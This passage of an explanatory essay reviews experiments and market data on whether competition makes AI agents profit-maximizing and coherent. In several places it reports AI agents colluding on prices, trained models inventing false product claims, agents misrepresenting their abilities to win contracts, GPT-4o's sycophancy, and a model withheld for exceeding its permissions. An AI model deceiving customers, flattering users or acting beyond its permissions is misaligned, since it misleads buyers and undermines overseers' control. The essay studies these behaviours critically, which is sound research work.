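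Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might allow more trades, so some of the shortfall may come from the time limit. But the instructions warned traders that a round would end once orders reached a cap, without giving its size. A buyer with a limit of $3.25 who turns down an ask of $2.00 to save a cent risks losing a gain of $1.25. This is poor profit maximization by agents whose only assigned goal was to maximize profit, and the problem is hard to detect from a single offer.

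AI agents can also keep prices higher than self-interested competitors would. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for competing firms. The agents quickly settled on prices above the level at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, although they hadn't been told to collude and could communicate only through prices. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed prices considerably. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) found the same when AI agents chose how much to produce, with prices sometimes at least double the level that self-interested firms would reach. Struski and colleagues warn against calling every high price collusion, because AI traders may miss the competitive price without coordinating.

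It isn't clear that the agents' high prices would survive market selection. In the models of Schaffer and Vega-Redondo, a firm that raises its output can end up richer than its rival even though the price falls, so copying the richer firm would tend to bring high prices down. Neither experiment removed or copied any agents, so the high prices show how the agents behave when they can't go out of business.

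### Twenty calculators

Pilgrim and colleagues built selection into their simulated market. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each round, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other there were no fines, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. A new agent replaced it, with a prompt the model had rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral version there was no money, and each round the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of others chosen at random.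 Each version ran ten times.

The payment rules set a clear condition for survival. If an agent answers correctly with probability a, its average earnings per round where errors are fined are

100 − 500 × (1 − a)

which is zero when a is 0.8. An agent therefore needs to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to stay in business for long. In the market that charges for tokens, an agent that uses t tokens earns 100 − t, so it breaks even at 100 tokens, however bad its answers.

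| Version | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At the start, the average agent lost 215 units a round in the first market and 209 in the second. At that rate, an agent with 1,000 units would go bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, the average agent facing fines was making 70 units a round, out of a possible 100, while the average agent paying for tokens was still losing 60.

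In the second market, selection moved the agents much closer to profit, but the average agent still did not make one. The population survived because each new agent brought in another 1,000 units, the kind of outside support that Friedman allowed for. An economist who assumed that the survivors were maximizing profit would have predicted roughly the right direction of change but the wrong amount. The most profitable agent in that market would write only a number, and the choice of number would not affect its profit.

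The prompts changed because some lasted longer than others, as in Alchian's example of the travellers who happened to choose the road with petrol. The agents did not work out the changes themselves. Nobody told them the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory and got no feedback. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rule either. By the end, prompts in the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator".

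### How much of the change was selection

In the neutral version, a control with no money or selection, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise isn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out a mutation bias, a tendency for the model to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. If so, some of the rise in accuracy under fines would have happened without the fines.

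Rewriting alone probably caused less than half of that rise, although the figures suggest about half. The neutral version replaced two agents a round, while the market with fines averaged 0.74 bankruptcies a round, so prompts in the market with fines were rewritten fewer times and had less chance to drift. Final accuracy was also significantly higher under fines than in the neutral version. The rise in tokens was not significantly larger under fines, so Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the other three of the four changes to selection and leave that one open.

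The fall in accuracy to 10 per cent is better evidence, because rewriting seems to push prompts towards longer and more accurate answers, and selection pushed them the other way strongly enough to outweigh that.

That market neither rewarded accuracy nor penalized errors. Accuracy fell because it is tied to response length. A model that writes out a long multiplication step by step uses more tokens and gets more answers right. The correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 within the neutral version alone, so selection didn't create the link. Length and accuracy are correlated traits, like the workshop's popular design and its poor pricing rule, but here the connection lies inside the model, so a rival can't easily copy one without the other.

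Predicting what a charge on tokens would do therefore requires knowing both the charge and which other abilities depend on tokens in that particular model. Similarly, forecasts about firms in Nelson and Winter's theory depended on knowing the firms' routines.

The market that charged for tokens also lost most of its variety. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from one of the original 20, and on average the leading family made up 93 per cent of the population. The market with fines kept about five families and the neutral version nearly seven. If customers in the second market suddenly started checking answers, hardly any agents would still show their working, though rewriting could eventually produce more that did.

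The speed of all this depends on how harsh the market was. An ordinary agent had five rounds to live, and one wrong answer cost five times what an answer earned. Pilgrim and colleagues used a pilot run to adjust the number of agents, the number of rounds and the instruction for rewriting, and they used one model and one sort of task. The customers in their experiment keep paying for wrong answers forever, which few real customers would do if they noticed. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that nobody checks the answers in some kinds of work, where the example is less far-fetched than it looks.

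### Selection with strategy mixed in

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that used the same three ingredients but told the agents about them. Groups of 12 agents play a giving game, each starting with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds the agents form pairs, and one agent in each pair gives away as much as it likes while the other receives double that amount. If every agent always gave everything, the average final holding would be 30,720 units. After the last round, the richest half survive, and six newcomers write their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. The experiment runs for ten generations.

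Selection works against generosity unless other agents reward it. If two agents start with 10 units each and gifts are doubled, an agent that gives away 5 ends with 5, and its partner ends with 20. Giving makes the group richer but lowers the giver's rank, and rank decides who survives. A generous agent can last only if others see what it did and give more to it later.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations, while GPT-4o groups became less cooperative and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups showed no reliable change. Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50 per cent of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but it seems that the same selection rule can produce quite different outcomes from nearly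 the same starting level of cooperation.

Since the agents knew that only the better half would continue, some of the change may be strategic. Vallinder and Hughes also had no neutral version, without selection on performance. They noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents less so, which is what a mutation bias would produce. So their results show that models respond differently to such a game, but not how much of the difference selection caused.

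One strategy that Claude agents had arrived at by the tenth generation includes an instruction to raise donations by seven percentage points in the last 14 per cent of rounds. Agents didn't know how many rounds there would be, so the instruction never took effect, but they copied it anyway. Alchian's imitators couldn't tell which of a successful firm's habits had made it successful, so they would have kept the instruction too.

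In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) selected messages instead of agents. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers, played by another model, chose the pitch they preferred, and El and Zou trained each model on its winning pitches. They did the same with election statements and social media posts. In a variant, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. Another model checked the trained models' messages for false claims and other harmful content.

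The trained models generally won more customers, and harmful content rose in nine cases out of ten. One untrained model left the material out of its pitch for a watch case, while the trained version called the case silicone, which isn't in the product description. The models had been told to stay truthful, and, as in the market for arithmetic, nobody had rewarded falsehood as such.

The size of the effect varies a lot, and some of the headline percentages make it look larger than it is. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these results for Llama come from different training methods. One method raised sales by 6.3 per cent and false claims by 5.7 per cent, and the other raised sales by 5.9 per cent and false claims by 14 per cent. That 14 per cent rise was from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or from about 23 pitches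 to 27 if each of the 1,024 test products got one pitch.

Qwen also made more false claims in sales, although its sales barely rose. The strongest result is for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent while the posts won more comparisons. But disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent, and Llama still gained readers. Whether greater success comes with less honesty seems to depend on the model and the task, and the link between tokens and accuracy might too in a different market.

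El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on messages picked at random. That comparison would have shown how much of the change came from the customers' choices and how much from training a model on its own writing. In their test with people, participants chose the trained Llama's pitches 520 times out of 925, so the simulated customers' taste was not wholly artificial.

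### Agents that adjust themselves

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a job market in which AI agents with public reputations bid for small jobs or skip a round to train. No agent is removed or copied in the main experiments. The agents adapt in Alchian's sense, because they see results and change what they do.

The agents respond to the rules roughly as economists would expect. When the market published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut each other, and late in the game the average winning bid was 61 per cent of the client's budget, compared with 71 per cent when it did not. Paying by quality instead of a flat fee roughly doubled the value that clients got, from 0.31 to 0.66 on the researchers' scale. The effect on training was less consistent and varied with how the reputation system worked.

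Real markets will have both adaptation and selection, which can fail in different ways. If customers stop checking answers, an agent that adapts has to notice before it can take advantage. A population under selection drifts toward exploiting this without anyone noticing, as the silent calculators did. Looking for bad intentions in the agents' reasoning would therefore catch the first problem but miss the second. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an intermediate case, an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions, came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts as a result.

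### Did anyone measure coherence?

None of these experiments tested whether an agent's choices fit one stable set of preferences. Pilgrim and colleagues measured accuracy and tokens, but accuracy can rise or fall without any change in consistency. For example, an agent that answers zero to every problem is perfectly consistent and almost always wrong. Vallinder and Hughes measured donations, El and Zou measured customers won and false claims, and Struski and colleagues measured prices and efficiency.

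Chiu and colleagues had a model score the reasoning that agents gave for their decisions, including how well they planned, which covered keeping to a coherent policy over many rounds. The planning score had a correlation of about 0.70 with earnings. Since a good model may both plan well and earn well for other reasons, they also varied the prompts. Agents prompted to plan had an average market share of 13.9 per cent, against 11.1 per cent for agents whose prompts didn't ask for planning.

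This is modest evidence that planning helps. But the score is based on what agents wrote about their choices, and an agent can give a sensible reason for each bid even when its bids contradict one another. Consistency alone also wasn't enough to match the best AI agents, which took about 15 per cent of the market. One of the comparison programs, which always bid 90 per cent of the budget and worked through the jobs in a fixed order, took 7.1 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick took only 3.7 per cent, apparently because it couldn't keep up a consistent approach to bidding and training.

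### An experiment that would

A better test could keep Pilgrim and colleagues' design and change the task. Suppose 20 agents buy supplies for an office. Each round, an agent earns 100 units and makes several choices between pairs of suppliers. In one version, a broker looks for agents with circular preferences and charges them each time they trade around the circle. In a second version, there is no broker, so circular preferences cost nothing, and survival depends on how little agents pay for supplies. A third version removes agents at random.

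Researchers would need to measure coherence separately, outside the market, so that the test doesn't affect which agents survive. After each round, they could ask every agent to compare three suppliers two at a time, shuffling the order and wording, and count how often the answers are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, so an agent that chose at random, or always chose the supplier listed first, would give circular answers 25 per cent of the time on average. Researchers already use similar tests on AI models outside markets.

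Comparing the three versions would separate explanations that are now hard to tell apart. If circular choices became rarer only where the broker operates, selection against incoherence would be the likely cause. If they became rarer in the second version too, coherence would probably be spreading because careful agents both buy well and choose consistently. If they also became rarer when agents were removed at random, the rewriting would be responsible. Adding a charge for tokens would test whether pressure to write less also makes agents less consistent.

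The size of the loss from inconsistent choices matters most. In the earlier example, an office's agent wasted about 0.2 per cent of its spending this way. In this market, 0.2 per cent of an agent's earnings is a fifth of a unit a round, so an agent that otherwise broke even would take 5,000 rounds to lose its starting 1,000 units. If the market also fined errors at 500 units, one unlucky mistake would cancel 2,500 rounds of advantage from being coherent. The broker's charge should therefore vary between runs, from a fraction of a unit up to 50 or so, to find where selection starts to act against incoherent agents. A result obtained only at 50 units would be weak evidence about agents whose inconsistencies cost pennies.

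The experiment would also need more than ten runs of each version, because ten runs were too few to tell whether a 29-point rise in accuracy was drift or chance. It should use several models, because agents running on the same model may share its inconsistencies.

The researchers would have to change the market after selection to learn anything about the agents' goals. Suppose the surviving agents always buy from supplier A, which has been the cheapest for 25 rounds. Their choices are coherent, and could come from a prompt to buy cheaply or a prompt to buy from A. If A then doubles its prices, agents told to buy cheaply will switch suppliers, and agents told to buy from A will keep paying. The result is easy to interpret here because the prompts are in plain English. If selection had acted on the models' weights instead, the researchers would have only the agents' behaviour as evidence, and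 would need to make many such changes, of kinds the agents had never encountered.

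## Observations of the AI market and of coherence in AI models

AI developers already compete for customers, and usage data give some idea of what those customers reward. Researchers have also tested whether AI models make more consistent choices as they become more capable. These are separate studies, and neither kind measures whether consistent models sell better.

### What buyers pay for

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied purchases of AI models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. They rated the models with an index that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Selection had a wide variety of models to act on, since the number that had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651 during 2025. But only ten developers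 made closed models, which nobody else can run without the developer's permission. The other models were open, so anyone can download their weights.

Open models are this market's closest equivalent to the wheat in Enke's example. Several companies may sell access to the same open model, with the same weights. Yet their prices differ widely, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that a seller who cuts its price by 10 per cent attracts only about 12 per cent more tokens. In Enke's market, a farm that charged more than the others would sell nothing. Some sellers of open models are faster than others. The estimate is also based on day-to-day price changes, so buyers may respond more strongly over a year, but in the short run an expensive seller can keep most of its customers.

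Buyers also paid far more for closed models than for open ones with the same test score. Open models were about 87 per cent cheaper, but their share of OpenRouter's tokens peaked at 45 per cent in August 2025 and had fallen back to 25 per cent by December. Either the tests miss something that buyers value, or buyers distrust open models for reasons such as privacy and customer support.

More recent figures suggest that buyers do respond to price when they have a year to do it. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026, although the amount they handled was still growing. Closed models of all kinds had handled about 80 per cent in the middle of 2025, when they cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open models cost $0.23. The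 two shares don't cover quite the same models, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, which probably switch more easily than a bank or a hospital would.

Few buyers insist on the best model. In December 2025, 90 per cent of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on the index, while the best scored more than 0.7. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. *State of AI* (2026), an industry report on 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes a similar split between businesses that pay high prices for important tasks and hobbyists who look for something cheap. But it also says that some nearly free models get little use, partly because developers don't find them reliable enough to build on.

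### Why unreliable agents sell

Even the best agents fail often. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models of its time, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours with 50 per cent success, but tasks of only about 3 hours with 80 per cent success. The 16-hour figure is a lower bound because METR considers its measurements above that length unreliable. Businesses were already paying for earlier models that could manage only much shorter tasks.

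*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) explains why such agents find customers. People want an agent for its results, so they may accept a somewhat worse decision if it takes them much less effort. A cheap agent can also keep trying until it succeeds.

If an agent completes a task half the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 97 per cent of the time. So a buyer who can easily check the results has a cheap remedy for random failures, and little reason to pay much more for an agent without them. Retrying doesn't help if the buyer can't recognize a good result or the agent makes the same mistake every time. Inconsistent agents should therefore be at the greatest competitive disadvantage where mistakes are hard to spot or undo, as when an agent pays the wrong supplier.

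### How long a lead lasts

The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of tokens, and none of them had existed that February. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the most capable model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks.

That leaves selection little time to act on small differences. Even with the 10-per-cent-a-week advantage supposed earlier, coherent agents would grow from 10 to only about 18 per cent of the market in seven weeks. The advantage would then disappear unless the next generation of models also had it.

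Whether it does is largely up to the developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while rival models hardly lost any customers. Buyers who had already chosen Claude were moving to a successor that Anthropic had designed. By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap, mostly added new use without taking it from other models.

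Buyers also tend to stay with the models they already use. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that many apps on OpenRouter use several models. But more than half the firms on Azure used only one in any given month, and most of the others gave more than 90 per cent of their work to a single model. Switching can be costly because providers store the context of long tasks to make repeated requests cheaper, and customers lose this stored context when they leave (*Token Economics for LLM Agents*, 2026). So an office might keep a worse purchasing agent even if it could replace it in an afternoon.

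### Who decides which models survive

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, too ready to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI released the update after successful trials with small groups of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

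The ratings worked like a small market, in which users rewarded flattery and training made the model more flattering. OpenAI chose the withdrawal deliberately, though probably partly for commercial reasons, since users were complaining publicly and some might have left. But it acted before any loss of customers could have forced it to, so this was adaptation in Alchian's sense. The episode resembles the simulated sales pitches that became less truthful as they won more customers, except that here someone was watching and could reverse the change.

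Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Customers had no part in that decision, and they might not have rejected such a model, since someone who receives finished work may never learn that the agent exceeded its permissions to produce it. OpenAI's choice also doesn't bind its rivals. If one of them sold a model with the same fault and customers liked the results, the trait could persist in the market.

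This was also not a choice for or against coherence. An agent that breaks into a supplier's database to find the lowest price may be pursuing one goal very consistently. Developers who select agents for obedience could end up with agents that stop and ask more often, whether or not those agents' choices are consistent with one another.

Investors also help decide which developers survive by covering costs that customers' payments don't, as in Friedman's exception for outside resources. CNBC reported in 2024 that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which uses Amazon's cloud service and chips to train its models. According to Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, the way developers charge for tokens suggests that they put growth ahead of short-term profit. Investment is a form of market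 selection, because a developer that can't raise money has to shrink. But investors select whole companies based on forecast earnings, and they are unlikely to know whether a model's choices are consistent.

Growing demand also protects weak developers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) found that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. If the whole market grew at that rate, a developer could lose a third of its market share without losing revenue.

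### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether 23 AI models had consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two events it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, with the events in both orders, to estimate the probability that a model would choose one event over the other.

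They then looked for a set of scores that would account for all these choices. In their model, the value an AI gives to an event varies around an average μ with a variance of σ², and the AI picks whichever event it values more at that moment. The probability that it prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the difference into a probability. If x has an average one unit higher than y and both variances are 1, the AI picks x about 76 per cent of the time. The better one set of scores predicts the choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

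The scores predicted choices better for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences also became rarer, falling below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. Random choice would make 25 per cent of triples circular, and a model that ranked the events and followed its ranking in 90 per cent of comparisons would still make 9 per cent circular, so the largest models must have been very decisive.

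More capable models also came closer to maximizing expected utility, in that they valued a lottery closer to the average value of its prizes. But when Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, even the largest models named their highest-scoring option only a little more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated an event's score from a model's internal activity. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted scores did. This is better evidence than choices alone that the scores reflect something inside the model. But a ranking of events isn't a goal, and the models only chose between descriptions of events, without acting to bring any of them about.

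Averaging over the two orders in which a pair of events is presented can also hide incoherence. A model that always picked the first event would choose each one half the time, so it would look indifferent. Larger models are more decisive, which suggests that they do this less, but the averages don't measure how much order still affects their choices.

Hadfield and Koh, however, cite research that disputes whether language models have stable preferences, and a 2025 study in which almost all the models tested did barely better than guessing on profit-maximization problems. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently and still be bad at finding the action that leads to the best one.

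### Inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose an office repeatedly asks three agents to order 100 chairs.

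| What the agent orders | Average | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 110 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence". They measured it by giving models the same task at least 30 times, using versions of the formula suited to each task. The tasks included science questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family.

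The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty didn't fully explain the pattern. When Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter answers to the same question, the longer ones were much less consistent, although about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more consistent and perhaps less, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, they learned the right target more quickly than they learned to move towards it steadily.

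Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number but left bias unchanged, so, like trying again, it helps only with random failures. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the last one. They expect advanced AI's failures at hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

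RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of error due to variance is not what people ordinarily mean by incoherence, and that the experiments don't support conclusions about future AI. The objection to the definition is strong, because a model can become more incoherent by this measure while its bias and variance both fall. If a better model reduces bias² from 50 to 5 and variance from 50 to 20, its total error falls from 100 to 25, but the share due to variance rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

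Critics described a more extreme case to Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, in which variance was tiny and bias was far smaller. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in, and that he trusts simple measurements more than thought experiments about very capable AI. His reply makes sense if the worry is that an AI will consistently pursue the wrong goal. It doesn't help show whether AI is becoming more coherent, because variance's share of the error doesn't measure how large the error is.

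*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the particular models tested. A commenter on RobertM's post finds it odd that anyone would expect agents to become less coherent in an industry that competes to keep them coherent for longer. That competition is real, but it is aimed at reducing failures overall. Developers could reduce variance every year and still reduce bias faster, so that variance made up a growing share of the remaining failures.

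The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. A model could rank three suppliers the same way every time and still lose track of what it had ordered halfway through a long job. Buyers pay for finished jobs, so such errors matter more to them than consistent rankings.

### Is the market the cause?

Neither study included sales data. Mazeika and colleagues compared consistency with capability, and Hägele and colleagues compared it with model size and the length of reasoning. Capable models often sell well, but a correlation between consistency and capability doesn't show that customers caused the change in consistency.

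Some of the differences clearly arose without any influence from customers. One developer made the Qwen3 models in different sizes, and customers did not make the large ones behave differently from the small ones. The models that learned to imitate a program never had any customers.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their preferences become more alike, even across developers. They suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. Hadfield and Koh note that language models are trained on economics textbooks and many accounts of how people make economic decisions, which might teach them to choose like the agents in those textbooks.

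Buyers are unlikely to have wanted some of the preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Even if competition did make GPT-4o's preferences more consistent, their content came from something else.

The market could still make models more coherent indirectly. Money from customers and investors pays for larger models, and by Mazeika and colleagues' measure larger models have more consistent preferences. Coherence would then be correlated with the abilities that people pay for, as accuracy was correlated with length in the simulated market for arithmetic, and its spread would depend on buyers continuing to choose large models. Much of the demand on OpenRouter is for models well below the best, so the models in everyday use may be less consistent than the top-ranked ones.

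A direct test would compare models with the same benchmark scores and prices to see whether those with more consistent choices gained customers. It would need to account for firms that rarely switch models and for the premium buyers pay for closed models that benchmark scores don't explain. Otherwise, a consistent model from a trusted brand would seem to have won customers through its consistency, even if they chose it for the brand.
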